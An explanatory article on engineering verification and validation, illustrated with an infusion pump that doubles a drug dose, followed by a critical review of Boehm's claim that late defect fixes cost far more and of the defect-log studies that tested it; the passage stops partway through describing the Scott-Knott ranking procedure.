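# Verification and validation in engineering, and Boehm's claim about the cost of late fixes

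## The two questions and how engineers use them

Verification and validation are the two kinds of checking that engineers do on a system before people depend on it. Verification compares the system, or an intermediate product such as a design, with its specification, the written or formal statement of what it must do. Validation compares the system, or the specification itself, with the needs of the people it is for, in the conditions where they will use it. Engineers of aircraft, medical devices and spacecraft do both, but the best-known wording comes from Barry Boehm, an American software engineer at the aerospace company TRW. Boehm drew the distinction in a 1979 conference paper, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*, and repeated it in a 1984 article in the magazine *IEEE Software*. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Validation and Verification*,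 a textbook extract, quotes the 1984 version, in which the question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?"

Boehm also claimed that a mistake costs more to correct the later engineers find it. Engineers have since asked the same two questions about AI models, whose developers have written down only part of what people want from the models.

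In the GlobalSpec extract, validation means understanding the customer's intent, and verification means satisfying it. (Intent here is what the people concerned want from a system, whether or not they have written it down.) This overstates what verification achieves, because specifications can contain mistakes, and a team can satisfy every line of one without satisfying the customer's intent. Boehm (1979), surveying his field in *Software Engineering*, argued that engineers who accept an arbitrary specification and turn it into a correct program have done only part of their job. They also have to help produce a suitable specification and make sure that the result is useful. He described an order-processing project whose programmers applied a top-down approach well but had spent too little effort on defining the problem they started from. The finished system was more error-prone and more frustrating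 to use than the cumbersome manual one before it.

### A pump that doubles the dose

An infusion pump delivers a drug from a bag into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Its specification might contain three requirements. A requirement is a single statement of something a system must do or a condition it must meet. The pump must keep within 5 per cent of the set rate. It must stop and sound an alarm when the bag runs empty. It must resume at the previous rate when a nurse hangs a new bag and presses start.

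Nobody wrote a requirement about the strength of the drug. The pharmacy sometimes runs out of bags that hold 1 milligram per millilitre and sends bags that hold 2 instead. A patient on 5 millilitres an hour has been receiving 5 milligrams an hour. When the nurse changes the bag, the pump resumes at 5 millilitres an hour, as specified, and the patient receives 10 milligrams an hour.

The gap in the specification is a defect, meaning a mistake in a requirement, a design or a program that someone has to correct. The doubled dose is a failure, meaning that a running system did not do what it should. A defect can stay in a product for years without causing a failure, as this one will in any hospital whose pharmacy never changes the drug's strength.

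Whether an hour at 10 milligrams counts as a failure depends on the oracle, the engineers' term for whatever determines whether an observed result is correct. An oracle may be a test, a reference answer or a person. The UC Irvine course slides *Lifecycle V&V* define testing as running the product on selected inputs in a known environment and checking the results against an oracle. The pump passes if the oracle is the specification, because a measuring cylinder shows 5 millilitres, but it fails if the oracle is the doctor's prescription. The same pump, bag and hour of running can therefore serve for a verification test or a validation test, depending on the oracle.

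Passing one kind of check therefore guarantees nothing about the other, and all four combinations can occur.

| | Passes validation | Fails validation |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes verification** | The specification requires a strength check at every bag change, and the pump performs it. | The pump resumes at the old rate, as specified, and doubles the dose. |
| **Fails verification** | The specification requires the pump to resume at the old rate, but a programmer who once worked on a ward made it stop until the nurse enters the strength. | The pump resumes at the old rate and also drifts 12 per cent away from it. |

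A tester who compares the pump with its specification after the programmer's unauthorised improvement will rightly report a defect, but it is the specification that needs correcting. If the manager leaves it unchanged, the next programmer to read it may well change the pump to match and bring back the doubled dose.

### Four properties of a specification

Boehm's two papers on the subject deal mostly with checks a team can make before it writes any code. He asked for four properties in a specification. It is complete if all its parts are present and fully worked out, with nothing left "to be determined". It is consistent if its provisions don't conflict with one another or with higher-level documents. It is feasible if the system it describes will be worth more over its life than it costs, so a design that a firm can build but can't afford to maintain is not feasible. It is testable if there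 is an affordable way to find out whether the finished product satisfies it.

*The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes* (Easterbrook, 1996) describes such checks on software for the Space Station. NASA had a contractor that took no part in the development examine the requirements for recovering from errors on the station's main communications bus. The English text contained so many "ands" and "ors" that readers could hardly interpret it, and it still had a "TBD" in place of the length of a pause. The analysts rewrote the conditions as a logic table, turned the table into a formal model and used a tool to check that every combination of failure conditions had at least one recovery action and that none had two different ones. The tool found a significant number of combinations with more than one action, because nobody had stated the assumption that the software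 would carry out its tests in the order the document listed them.

To illustrate testability, Boehm's *Software Engineering* quoted an untestable requirement from a 1961 paper by W. A. Hosier: "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." No test can show that a program meets this requirement, because nobody has said what would be unsatisfactory. Eighteen years later, Boehm found that the phrase "appropriate response" had caused the same problem in projects his students described in term papers. A requirement that the pump "respond appropriately to a change of bag" would be untestable for the same reason. Anybody with a pump and a bag could test a requirement that the pump deliver nothing after a change of bag until a nurse has entered the drug's strength. To illustrate feasibility, Boehm cited a neatly structured real-time system that could not run in real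 time under its users' workload. An early analysis of that workload would have revealed the problem.

These checks would probably not have caught the pump's missing requirement if the analysts had only the document to work from. They could have drawn up a table of every alarm against every state of the pump and found no empty cell, because nobody had thought to add a column for strength. A careful reader or a tool can check whether a specification is internally complete, but only somebody who knows the ward can check whether it leaves out something needed there. *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) counts the internal checks as verification, because a reader can find contradictions and ambiguities in a specification without consulting users.

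### The V-shaped life cycle

Engineers divide a project into phases, such as requirements, design, coding, testing and operation, and often draw them as a V. The left arm runs down from the customer's needs to the smallest parts, and the right arm runs back up through the tests. The *ETLS 509* course slides (Engelman, 2016) pair customer requirements with the acceptance test, system requirements with the system test, subsystem requirements with the subsystem test, and component requirements with the component test.

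The pump's manufacturer starts at the top left by recording what hospitals need. Its engineers turn that into system requirements, including the 5 per cent accuracy. They divide the pump into a motor unit, a controller and an alarm and write requirements for each, then for components such as the software function that converts millilitres per hour into motor steps. At the bottom, somebody builds the parts. On the way up, the component test feeds rates into that function and compares the number of steps with the component requirement. The subsystem test runs the controller and motor unit and checks them against their requirements. The system test measures what the whole pump delivers, and in the acceptance test nurses try the pump.

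Each test's oracle, the source of its expected results, is the document at the same level on the left arm of the V. A team can therefore write the test when it writes the requirement, before there is anything to run. Someone who tries to write a test for "respond appropriately" will find out right away that the requirement is too vague to test.

The V also shows why the missing requirement is so hard to catch. The defect enters at the top left, and the component, subsystem and system tests all pass because each takes its expected results from a document with the same gap. The acceptance test is the first that could expose the defect, and only if a nurse in the trial happens to hang a bag of a different strength.

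The V is misleading if read as a timetable. Pezzè and Young, who print a version of it, warn that it does not prescribe a sequence and that the same comparisons are needed if a team develops its documents and code in parallel or in repeated rounds. In their version, users also review the system's outward behaviour while the team is still settling it, well before the acceptance test. Easterbrook called the textbook habit of confining validation to the start and end of a project "misguided", because it assumes that a team can capture the customer's needs completely at the start and that those needs will not change.

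Boehm reported that at IBM's Santa Teresa software organisation, which produced about a million instructions a year, requirements changed by 25 per cent over the course of the average project, even though IBM set them itself. One company's figure from the 1970s does not establish a general rate, but it does count against any plan that depends on freezing the specification. Guidance for US federal agencies from NIST, the national standards institute, accordingly allows phases to overlap and calls for teams to repeat the relevant checks whenever they change the product or find an error in what they were checking.

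### What the standards mean by the words

People mistakenly quote the published definitions interchangeably because they are so similar. The pump that doubles the dose is a convenient example for testing each definition.

The standard most specific to the subject is IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In its 2004 edition, verification determines whether the products of an activity conform to that activity's requirements, and validation determines whether the software satisfies its intended use and its users' needs (IEEE, 2004). The pump passes verification and fails validation under these definitions, as it would under Boehm's.

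The University of Bergamo's lecture notes *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, which share their title with Pezzè and Young's chapter, set Boehm's questions beside a definition from the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for grading software organisations. The model defines validation as evaluating software during or at the end of development to see whether it satisfies "specified requirements". The pump passes because it satisfies all three of its specified requirements. This definition makes validation a last round of verification and leaves out Boehm's second question.

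ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management, defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that a product fulfils specified requirements, and validation as confirming that it fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use or application. Whether the pump fails validation therefore depends on what counts as a requirement. ISO 9000 uses that word more broadly than most engineers do, to include needs that people generally take for granted as well as those they have stated. A patient's need for the prescribed dose is surely one of them, so the pump fails validation, but readers have to look up the definition of "requirement" to see this.

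US rules for medical devices long had their own definitions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to require design controls after reviewing product recalls. According to FDA slides, adequate design controls might have prevented 44 per cent of the voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. The rules that followed in 1997 split validation in two. Design validation, in the copy of the definitions at meddevreg (2012), meant objective evidence that the device's specifications conform with user needs and intended uses. It was therefore a check on the specification, although the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also required manufacturers to test early production units under actual or simulated conditions of use. Process validation meant evidence that a manufacturing process consistently gives a product that meets its predetermined specifications. This is closer to what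 Boehm called verification, because a factory's process can be valid in this sense even if the specification is wrong and every pump it makes doubles the dose.

The confusion may have had practical effects. RAPS's *The Medical Device Validation Handbook* counts 86 citations for inadequate process validation in 2022 and suggests that the definition of validation may be at the root of the problem. The old rules also left "user needs" unclear because, as the Johner Institute's *Design Validation* points out, the FDA never defined the term.

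The FDA has now removed most of those definitions. *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) rewrote the agency's rules around ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers, effective February 2, 2026. The law firm King & Spalding lists "verification", "design validation" and "process validation" among the terms the agency removed in favour of the ISO wording.

Other agencies define the words differently. Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, a talk to systems engineers, compared the agencies' handbooks and found that the US aviation regulator's 2006 manual limited validation to checking that requirements are correct and complete. A pump maker who followed that manual would validate the pump's specification and call the ward trial something else. On the blog EvilTester (2018), a software tester asked whether the industry was defending two unclear words when it could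 talk directly about explicit requirements, implicit requirements and conditions of use. That is sound advice for someone planning a week of tests, but contracts and regulations use the words, and anyone who signs a contract needs to know what the product will be compared with.

### Solving the right equations

People who simulate physical processes on computers have their own version of the two questions, which the fluid dynamicist Patrick Roache did much to popularise in the 1990s. Verification means checking that they have solved the equations correctly, and validation means checking that those equations are the right ones for the process.

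Suppose that engineers simulate the flow through the pump's tube. The program replaces a continuous equation with small steps of length *h*, and this leaves an error of roughly *C·h^p*, where *C* is a constant and *p* is the order of the method. With a second-order method (*p* = 2), halving the step should cut the error to a quarter. The engineers do not know the exact answer, but they can run the program with steps *h*, *h*/2 and *h*/4, call the results *f₁*, *f₂* and *f₃*, and compute

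(*f₁* − *f₂*) / (*f₂* − *f₃*) ≈ 2^*p* = 4.

A ratio that settles near 4 is evidence that the program is solving its equations correctly, especially if the program also reproduces the known solution of a simpler case. A ratio stuck near 2 suggests a mistake in the program or a problem that does not suit the method.

The equations may still be wrong for the job. If they describe a rigid tube, they will miss what happens when a flexible one kinks. Pressure builds up behind the kink and the walls swell, and when the kink clears, the patient gets a small extra burst of the drug. Making *h* smaller will not reveal that burst, so engineers have to take measurements on a real tube.

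Engineers validate the model against a measurement, whereas they validate the pump itself against what nurses and patients need. Validating the model still depends on what people want to use it for. Armstrong reports that the handbook of the systems engineers' professional body calls for confirmation that a model correctly reflects the situation it is *intended* to model. For example, a rigid-tube model may be good enough for choosing a motor but useless for estimating the burst.

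### Is the distinction only relative?

Some engineers doubt that the two questions mark any real difference. Suppose the pump maker asks nurses how loud the alarm should be and gives the resulting figure to a subcontractor. The maker has validated that figure as a requirement, and the subcontractor treats it as a specification to verify against. The subcontractor then works out what the loudspeaker must do and passes that on to a supplier as a specification. Each firm's decision about what the right product is becomes the next firm's standard for building the product right, so "validation" and "verification" might only describe a firm's place in the supply chain.

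This objection has plenty of support in the literature. SEBoK's *System Validation*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, allows engineers to validate any element against a chosen reference, and counts a document as valid when it complies with the inputs of the task that produced it. Most other authors would call that check verification. Pezzè and Young themselves treat "specification" and "implementation" as roles. A detailed design is the implementation when a reviewer compares it with the overall design, and the specification when a tester compares the code with it.

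For Pezzè and Young, verification always compares two descriptions, while validation compares a description with actual needs. UC Irvine's *Requirements and Design Aspects Verification and Validation Aspects* gives the rule as validating the first description and then verifying each phase against the one before. Engineers can verify the loudspeaker against the subcontractor's document, and that document against the maker's, but they have to validate the maker's document against the needs of nurses, who must be able to hear the alarm on a ward at night. Writing those needs down more fully does not remove this last step, because somebody can always ask whether the new text has them right. The two checks therefore rely on different kinds of evidence. A good specification is precise enough to settle whether a given behaviour is acceptable, but validation, as Pezzè and Young put it, "necessarily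 involves human judgment", and so also involves misunderstanding and disagreement.

The paper *Software Requirements* describes a school of thought that tried to end the chain at the first document by holding that requirements are correct by definition, whether they consist of a bare "do payroll" or a detailed account of every subroutine. The school lost followers as the industry gained experience, because projects that treated every requirement alike, from statements of need to subroutine details, tended to end up with seriously deficient systems.

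The reply establishes that the two comparisons differ in kind, but it does not give validation a fixed target. The nurse wants the pump running again within seconds of a bag change, while the pharmacist wants it to stop until someone has entered the strength, and both are among the people the pump is for. Their needs also change, partly because of the pump. Easterbrook noted that new software makes new things possible and so changes what customers ask for. Boehm noted that users who receive unsuitable software find ways to work around it, and that those habits then become very hard to change.

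The objection also describes most engineers' work quite accurately, since those in the middle of the chain rarely work with anything but documents. The danger is that people at the top start working the same way. Armstrong had heard organisations under appraisal say that they left validation to the customer. When he asked systems engineering students to name validation risks and ways to reduce them early, most named technical risks to the specification and proposed extra tests against it or wider design margins. Few thought of visiting the site or showing a prototype to its intended users. These are one teacher's observations, and he gave no counts.

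## Boehm's cost curve and the company records behind it

Sending someone to a hospital ward, or building a prototype for nurses to try, costs money early in a project, when there is little to show for it. Boehm argued that this money was worth spending because mistakes cost far more to correct later. He drew the rising cost as a curve in a 1976 survey article and again in his 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*. In a journal paper he wrote in 1983 under the same title, he called the rise the "primary economic driver" of the way engineers divide a project into phases.

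### What the curve shows

Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, reprinted the curve and listed its sources. The horizontal axis shows the phase in which engineers detect and correct an error: requirements, design, code, development test, acceptance test or operation. The vertical axis shows the relative cost of the correction. On the line for large projects, a correction that costs 1 unit during requirements costs roughly 100 during operation. A flatter line represents "smaller software projects".

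The vertical axis is logarithmic, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. A straight line therefore means that the cost grows by the same factor at every phase, which is why textbooks call the rise exponential. A hundredfold rise over the five steps from requirements to operation means that the cost multiplies by 100^(1/5), or about 2.5, at each step. For a fivefold rise, the factor is about 1.4. The scale also makes large and small projects look more alike than they are. A line that ends at 5 climbs about a third as high on the page as one that ends at 100, although its final cost is a twentieth as large.

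The figures came from TRW, IBM, the telephone company GTE and Bell Laboratories. Boehm marked one value as the median of a survey at TRW, and for the smaller projects he cited his own work from 1980.

Boehm presented the curve alongside another finding from TRW and IBM, that requirements and design errors outnumber coding errors on large projects. In one TRW command-and-control project, all 24 types of tape-handling error were design errors, while the computation errors included 20 types of coding error and 8 types of design error. A team that waits until the code exists to start checking will therefore find most of its mistakes late, when, if the curve is right, they are expensive to fix.

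### Why a late correction might cost more

Boehm attributed the higher cost of late fixes to the work other people build on top of a mistake. By the later phases, a project has a lot of designs, code, documents and training material, and correcting a mistake means reworking and retesting whatever depends on it.

The infusion pump that doubles the dose shows how a late correction takes more work. If somebody notices during requirements that the drug's strength is missing, they only have to add a sentence. If they notice after design, the engineers also have to add a screen for entering the strength and rework what the controller does after a change of bag. After coding, programmers have to rewrite that part of the software and testers have to repeat their tests. Once hospitals own the pump, the manufacturer has to update every pump and manual, and nurses have to learn the new procedure.

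In *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2018) expressed the same idea as a multiplication. If one change in the requirements causes *X* changes in the design, each of which causes *Y* changes in the code, each of which causes *Z* changes in the tests, then the original change leads to *X* × *Y* × *Z* changes in the tests. Ladkin recalled 4.6 as Boehm's figure for a single step, and three steps of 4.6 multiply to about 97. He thought that nobody could put real numbers on *X*, *Y* and *Z*, and that it would take a lot of work to make the idea statistically testable.

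This mechanism should affect some defects much more than others. A commenter on *Diseased disciplines*, an essay by the software developer and consultant Laurent Bossavit, compared a poor decision about how to divide a program into parts with a bug in a routine that adds up a list of numbers. All the later code depends on how the program is divided, so the decision becomes harder to reverse every week. No later code depends on the bug, so fixing it next year may take no longer than fixing it today. An average over all of a company's defects will be high or low depending on the proportion of each kind.

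The cost of the last step, into operation, also depends on the product. Jones (2018), in *Another question*, wrote that the little data he had suggested the environment matters: a fault is generally cheap to fix where the program is cheap to run, and a fix can be very expensive where a company has a lot of hardware in the field. The owner of a website can correct a page for every visitor at once, but the pump's manufacturer has to reach every ward, even to fix a mistake that a programmer made the day before the pump went on sale.

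### When an early review pays for itself

A manager can turn the claim into a rule. An early review pays if

(defects caught) × (late cost − early cost) > cost of the review.

Suppose a specification contains 200 defects, a 400-hour review catches 60 per cent of them, or 120, and each early correction takes 2 hours. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) gives 60 per cent as the median yield of peer reviews and reports studies with yields from 31 to 93 per cent. The saving from the review then depends on the cost-to-fix ratio, which here is the time a late correction takes divided by the time an early one takes.

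| Cost-to-fix ratio | Hours per late correction | Hours of fixing saved | Saving after paying for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 200 | 23,760 | 23,360 |
| 5:1 | 10 | 960 | 560 |
| 1.5:1 | 3 | 120 | −280 |

The review breaks even at a ratio of 1 + 400 / (120 × 2), or about 2.7. The manager should pay for it whether the true ratio is 5 or 100, but cancel it if the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 100 would also justify a much more expensive review.

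The other numbers in the rule matter as much as the ratio. If the review catches only 31 per cent of the defects, the break-even ratio rises to about 4.2. If it catches 60 per cent but an early correction takes half an hour instead of two hours, the break-even ratio is about 7.7, so the review loses money at 5:1.

Defects also differ in how long they take to fix, which a single ratio doesn't show. Boehm and Basili estimated that about 80 per cent of avoidable rework comes from 20 per cent of the defects. If that holds for the 200 defects at an average ratio of 5:1, then 40 of them take 40 hours each to correct late and the other 160 take two and a half hours each. A review that catches 120 of the quick fixes saves 60 hours of fixing, while one that catches all 40 slow fixes and 80 quick ones saves 1,560. Both catch 60 per cent of the defects, so a manager who knows only that percentage can't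 tell whether the 400 hours were well spent.

The rule assumes that someone would have found and fixed all 120 defects later, but some defects never cause a failure. Defects also differ in how hard they are to find at each phase. In an ACCU post, *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, the software researcher Derek Jones objects that people who promise savings from early detection overlook the cost of detection. For example, users who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try a running program, in which case it may be cheaper to wait for the program.

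Boehm argued that an early check is worth paying for only if it is likely to identify the problem and its result does not cost too much or come too late to affect the decision. He had seen simulations that produced their first results the week after the company sent out its proposal, and others that were useless because nobody could tell whether the inputs were realistic. Some checks cost so little that they are worth running at almost any ratio of late to early repair costs. On a project with 186 modules, Boehm reported, a TRW tool that compared the modules' descriptions found more than 50 significant inconsistencies for less than $30 of computer time. That figure leaves out the engineers' time, but the check would have been worthwhile even if it had taken them a few days.

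### What Boehm and Basili changed in 2001

In 1987 Boehm included the cost of late fixes in a list of ten findings for software managers. The claim still came first when he revised the list in 2001 with Victor Basili, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, but they now wrote that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than doing so during requirements and design. They said they had added "often" because of what people had learned since 1987.

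For small, noncritical systems they put the ratio nearer to 5:1. They concluded that a team could build such systems less formally, by continually improving a prototype, as long as it still tried to get things right early.

They also thought that a good architecture could greatly reduce the ratio for large critical systems, by confining most corrections to small, self-contained modules. If a single module in the pump's program converts doses into motor steps, the engineers can add the drug's strength there instead of having to find and change a dozen separate conversions. Boehm and Basili's example was CCPDS-R, a missile-warning system of about a million lines that TRW built for the US Air Force and that Walker Royce described in a 1998 book on managing software projects. Their column gives neither a ratio for CCPDS-R nor a source for the figure of 5:1, so it supports the direction of both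 revisions better than their size.

The revision matters a great deal to anyone who plans with the curve. If architecture can flatten it, then the 100:1 ratio reflects how certain companies built certain systems, and a manager needs to know how a new system is put together before applying the ratio to it.

Boehm and Basili also became more careful about what counts as a mistake. They estimated that projects spend 40 to 50 per cent of their effort on rework that they could have avoided or done more cheaply earlier. They added that some rework is unavoidable, because users often discover what they need by trying a prototype. Managers, they said, should not discourage worthwhile changes by recording them as avoidable defects. A company that records every late change as a late defect will overstate what early checking could have saved.

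### What reliability costs over a system's life

Finding more defects early costs money. In the same column, Boehm and Basili estimated that highly dependable software costs about 50 per cent more per instruction to develop than software of low dependability, all else being equal. The estimate came from data on 161 projects, which Boehm's group used to fit a model for predicting software costs. After adjusting for 22 other factors, the group attributed a 53 per cent increase in cost to the reliability that the customer required.

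They then argued that cheaper maintenance offsets this. In their model, software of low dependability costs about 50 per cent more per instruction to maintain than to develop, while highly dependable software costs about 15 per cent less to maintain than to develop. They assumed that development accounts for 30 per cent of a typical system's lifetime cost and maintenance for 70 per cent, and concluded that the two kinds of software cost about the same over their lifetimes. They did not show their working, but treating the percentages as weights reproduces the result. Let 1 be the cost of developing an instruction at low dependability.

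- Low dependability: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35
- High dependability: 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × (0.85 × 1.5) = 1.34

The sum is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the 70 per cent. The dependable software costs more if maintenance has a weight below about 69 per cent. A 1978 survey of 487 business data-processing installations, which Boehm had cited in 1979, put development at 43 per cent of software effort and maintenance at 49. With those figures, the dependable software costs about 9 per cent more over its life.

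Neither sum includes the losses caused by failures when the software is in use. Boehm and Basili gave the example of a billing system of average dependability whose failures cost its owner about as much as the software itself, through lost sales, wasted working time and lawsuits. In their model, each step down in dependability means removing about a quarter as many defects. If losses rise fourfold with each step down and fall to a quarter with each step up, a system that costs 1 to build and maintain costs its owner 5 in total at low dependability and 1.25 at high. The low-dependability system then costs four times as much, which agrees with their "roughly three times higher" if the phrase is read literally, as an increase of three times the lower cost. The case for dependable software is therefore much stronger when the owner counts losses from failures as well as the cost of repairs.

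The same is true of the rule for reviews, which counts only hours of fixing. A manager who compares 400 hours of review with 960 hours of programming leaves out the harm a patient may suffer from an hour at double the dose. McConnell (2001) pointed out that no correction in the field was possible for two American space failures in 1999. A cost-to-fix ratio has no meaning for such defects because they have no late fix.

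### Where the numbers came from

Most software engineers learned the curve as an established fact. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, a 2021 post from It Will Never Work in Theory, reports that all four undergraduate textbooks checked taught the exponential increase. *Cost of Change on Software Teams*, from PMI, the professional body for project managers, says that Boehm discovered the exponential rise in the 1970s and that he later found it holds for agile teams too. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) says that other authors redrew the curve over the years as pyramids and histograms.

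Boehm did not publish the individual data points behind the original curve, so a reader can't tell how many projects or defects each company contributed or how widely they varied. He also did not define the unit of cost, which might have been programmers' hours, or money that also paid for retesting and computer time. The 1983 caption refers to the cost to "fix or change" software, which would include new customer requests as well as mistakes. The 2001 version refers to "finding and fixing", which adds the cost of the search. A ratio of 100:1 could mean something different under each definition.

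Even complete records would be hard to interpret, because the curve is supposed to compare the cost of correcting the same defect early and late, and a team corrects each defect only once. Companies can only compare defects they found early with different defects they found late, and the late ones may have been harder to fix all along. The commenter who described the addition bug made this point too. A simple loop that adds numbers fails visibly and soon, whereas a version that shares the work among several processors may fail only rarely. Programmers will find the second bug later and spend longer on it, but it would have taken longer to fix whenever they found it.

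The average cost per defect can also rise when no single correction has become harder. Suppose a test team spends 1,000 hours on each phase, however many defects it finds. If it finds 100 defects in one phase and 20 in the next, the average time per defect rises from 10 hours to 50. Bossavit objected to this kind of arithmetic, in which a company divides one total by another and treats the result as the cost of a defect.

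### The citations that Bossavit followed

In *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, Bossavit compares the spread of such claims to the children's game of telephone. He traced several sources cited in support of the curve and found that some did not contain what people had cited them for.

One is a 1999 conference presentation by Robert Grady, formerly of Hewlett-Packard. Authors cite it for a chart of how the cost of fixing a requirements defect depends on when it is found. According to *Diseased disciplines*, the chart actually shows how the cost of fixing a defect after release depends on the activity that created it. Since all the defects were found at the same stage, the chart can't show the effect of finding them later. The earliest mistakes are the most expensive, which would fit Boehm's mechanism, but Grady probably did not measure those costs. Bossavit found a 1989 article, apparently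 about the same study, in which Grady wrote that it "didn't accurately record the engineering times to fix the defects" and that he had used averages from other studies instead.

Writers usually attribute another set of figures to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", but the figures come from Roger Pressman's textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach*, first published in 1982. In the fifth edition, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and between 60 and 100 after release. The first edition gave 67 for correction after release, and Bossavit could find no reason for the change. Pressman said that the figures were based on actual costs from large projects, but he cited the notes of a 1981 IBM training course.

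*Rubric*, Bossavit's note on the institute, describes it as a training organisation in Los Angeles that offered advanced courses to managers and computer professionals. It had stopped using the name before 1982. Nobody has shown that it carried out a study, and any project data behind the course must date from 1981 or earlier.

Later authors nevertheless cited the course notes as research. *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty*, which Bossavit wrote as Morendil (2016), quotes a 2008 article in which the institute "has reported" that an error found after release costs up to 100 times more than one found in the maintenance phase. That comparison makes no sense, because maintenance begins at release. A 2014 conference paper cited Boehm and Basili for a ratio of 100:1, then stated that researchers at the institute had arrived at 200:1 in 2009, decades after the institute's name disappeared. For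 this it cited an IBM sales document, which had taken its data from a 1988 article by Boehm and his TRW colleague Philip Papaccio. The paper thus presented an old figure of Boehm's as a newer, independent correction to Boehm. The 1988 article also gave the highest ratio McConnell had seen in print, 50 to 200 times for requirements defects that reach the field.

Pressman's seventh edition, from 2010, used dollar figures instead of the earlier ratios, including an average of $977 to correct a defect. Morendil traced these figures partly to data from before 1977 and calculated that inflation alone would have raised $977 to about $3,265 by 2010. One of the underlying studies counted all changes together, so it could not isolate the cost of correcting defects.

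A reader of the 2016 post who had worked at the British computer maker ICL disagreed. He remembered reports from IBM and others that measured the cost of defects, and said Pressman's figures matched them at least in order of magnitude. Bossavit asked for the reports and promised to correct his own writing if they supported the figures. The reader's memory is some evidence that companies once measured this cost, but nobody can use it to check what they counted.

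### Unproven is not the same as false

Bossavit's work shows that many citations of the curve add nothing to the original evidence, but not that late corrections are cheap. In *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, another message to the system safety list, Morgan (2018) replied to Les Chambers, who had called the rising cost "the basis for spending millions on V&V". She wrote that "not true and not proven are not synonymous" and that good evidence might be missing simply because controlled trials are difficult and expensive. She also asked how many of the original studies Bossavit had examined rigorously.

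Her logic is right, especially for the original four companies. A misquotation in 2008 can't make an IBM measurement from 1974 less accurate. But an engineer who wants to spend millions needs a reason to believe the figure, and the difficulty of running a trial isn't one.

Ladkin accepted that nobody had proved the claim but defended using a number anyway. He argued that the true factor for a step between phases is unlikely to be 1 or 100,000. Business people routinely simplify a question until they can guess at an answer, and he thought a roughly indicative number was better than none. Chambers (2018), in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, likewise rejected the idea that people should ignore the rising cost in their decisions because they can't measure it reliably.

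A rough estimate of the ratio is good enough if every value in its range leads to the same decision. The 400-hour review saves more time than it takes if the ratio is above 2.7, so a manager who is confident that the ratio lies between 5 and 100 knows enough to decide. A manager who thinks it lies between 1 and 10 needs a better estimate. The mechanism is a good reason to expect some rise for mistakes that other work depends on, but not a basis for judging whether an ordinary project falls above or below 2.7. To find that out, a company has to record when each defect entered the system, when somebody removed it and how long the correction took. Researchers later analysed logs from 171 projects that had recorded these details.

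## Defect logs that test whether delay raises the cost

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested what they called the delayed issue effect, the claim that a defect takes much more effort to resolve the longer it stays in a system. They used logs from teams in six countries that followed the Team Software Process, a method of planning and tracking software work from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). They found no evidence of the effect in what they believed was the largest published study of it.

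### What the teams recorded

Developers on these teams timed their work with an electronic stopwatch and subtracted interruptions. For each defect, they recorded its type and the phases in which it was introduced and removed. A trained coach checked each team's records before sending them to the SEI. The developers also used these records to plan their own work, so they had a reason to keep them accurate.

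By November 2014 the SEI had logs from 212 projects, which involved 843 people and recorded 47,376 defects. Menzies and colleagues dropped 41 projects with fewer than 30 defects, which left 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Many of the teams wrote software for banks or consumers, and others worked on medical devices, aviation systems or engineering design tools.

A defect in these logs is any correction that a product needs after its author has finished it. A typing mistake counts if a reviewer finds it, but not if the author notices it while still writing. About a quarter of the corrections were to comments, messages and other documentation.

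### Minutes per defect

The researchers worked out the time for each defect from the checking task in which a team found it:

time per defect = time spent on the task ÷ number of defects found in the task

The researchers divided the total time people spent on a task by the number of defects they found and corrected. If three people spend half an hour inspecting a design, the task takes 90 minutes, and if they find and correct nine defects, that is 10 minutes per defect. The developers had also logged a separate "find and fix" time for each defect, but the researchers did not use it because it left out meetings and running tests.

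They then sorted the defects by the phase that introduced them and the phase that removed them, and kept every combination with at least 30 defects. The table gives their results for requirements defects. A "review" here is an author's check of their own work, and an "inspection" is a check by colleagues.

| Phase in which the team removed the defect | Median minutes | Ratio to requirements review | 90th percentile, minutes |
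|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 1.00 | 42 |
| Requirements inspection | 12 | 0.92 | 40 |
| Design review | 10 | 0.77 | 34 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 0.69 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 1.00 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 0.77 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 2.54 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 1.85 | 126 |

The medians for design and coding defects rose less. Design defects took 11 minutes at design review, 17 at integration test and 13 at system test. Coding defects took 10 minutes at code review and 16 at acceptance test. The largest ratio was 3, for defects from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes at requirements review and 24 at unit test.

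All these figures come from the paper's tables, because its prose doesn't always match them. For example, the increase between the start of a project and integration test is "2.16 to 4.37" in the prose, but 1.50 at the median and 1.97 at the 90th percentile in the tables.

### How the ranking test works

Times varied widely within each phase, so the researchers used the Scott-Knott procedure to tell a real rise from chance. It sorts groups of measurements into ranks. Requirements defects have eight groups, one for each row of the table.

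The procedure tries every way of cutting the ordered list of groups into two parts and picks the cut that separates the parts most. If the whole list has *l* measurements with median *μ*, and the parts have *m* and *n* measurements with medians *μₘ* and *μₙ*, it looks for the largest value of

(*m*/*l*)(*μₘ* − *μ*)² + (*n*/*l*)(*μₙ* − *μ*)².

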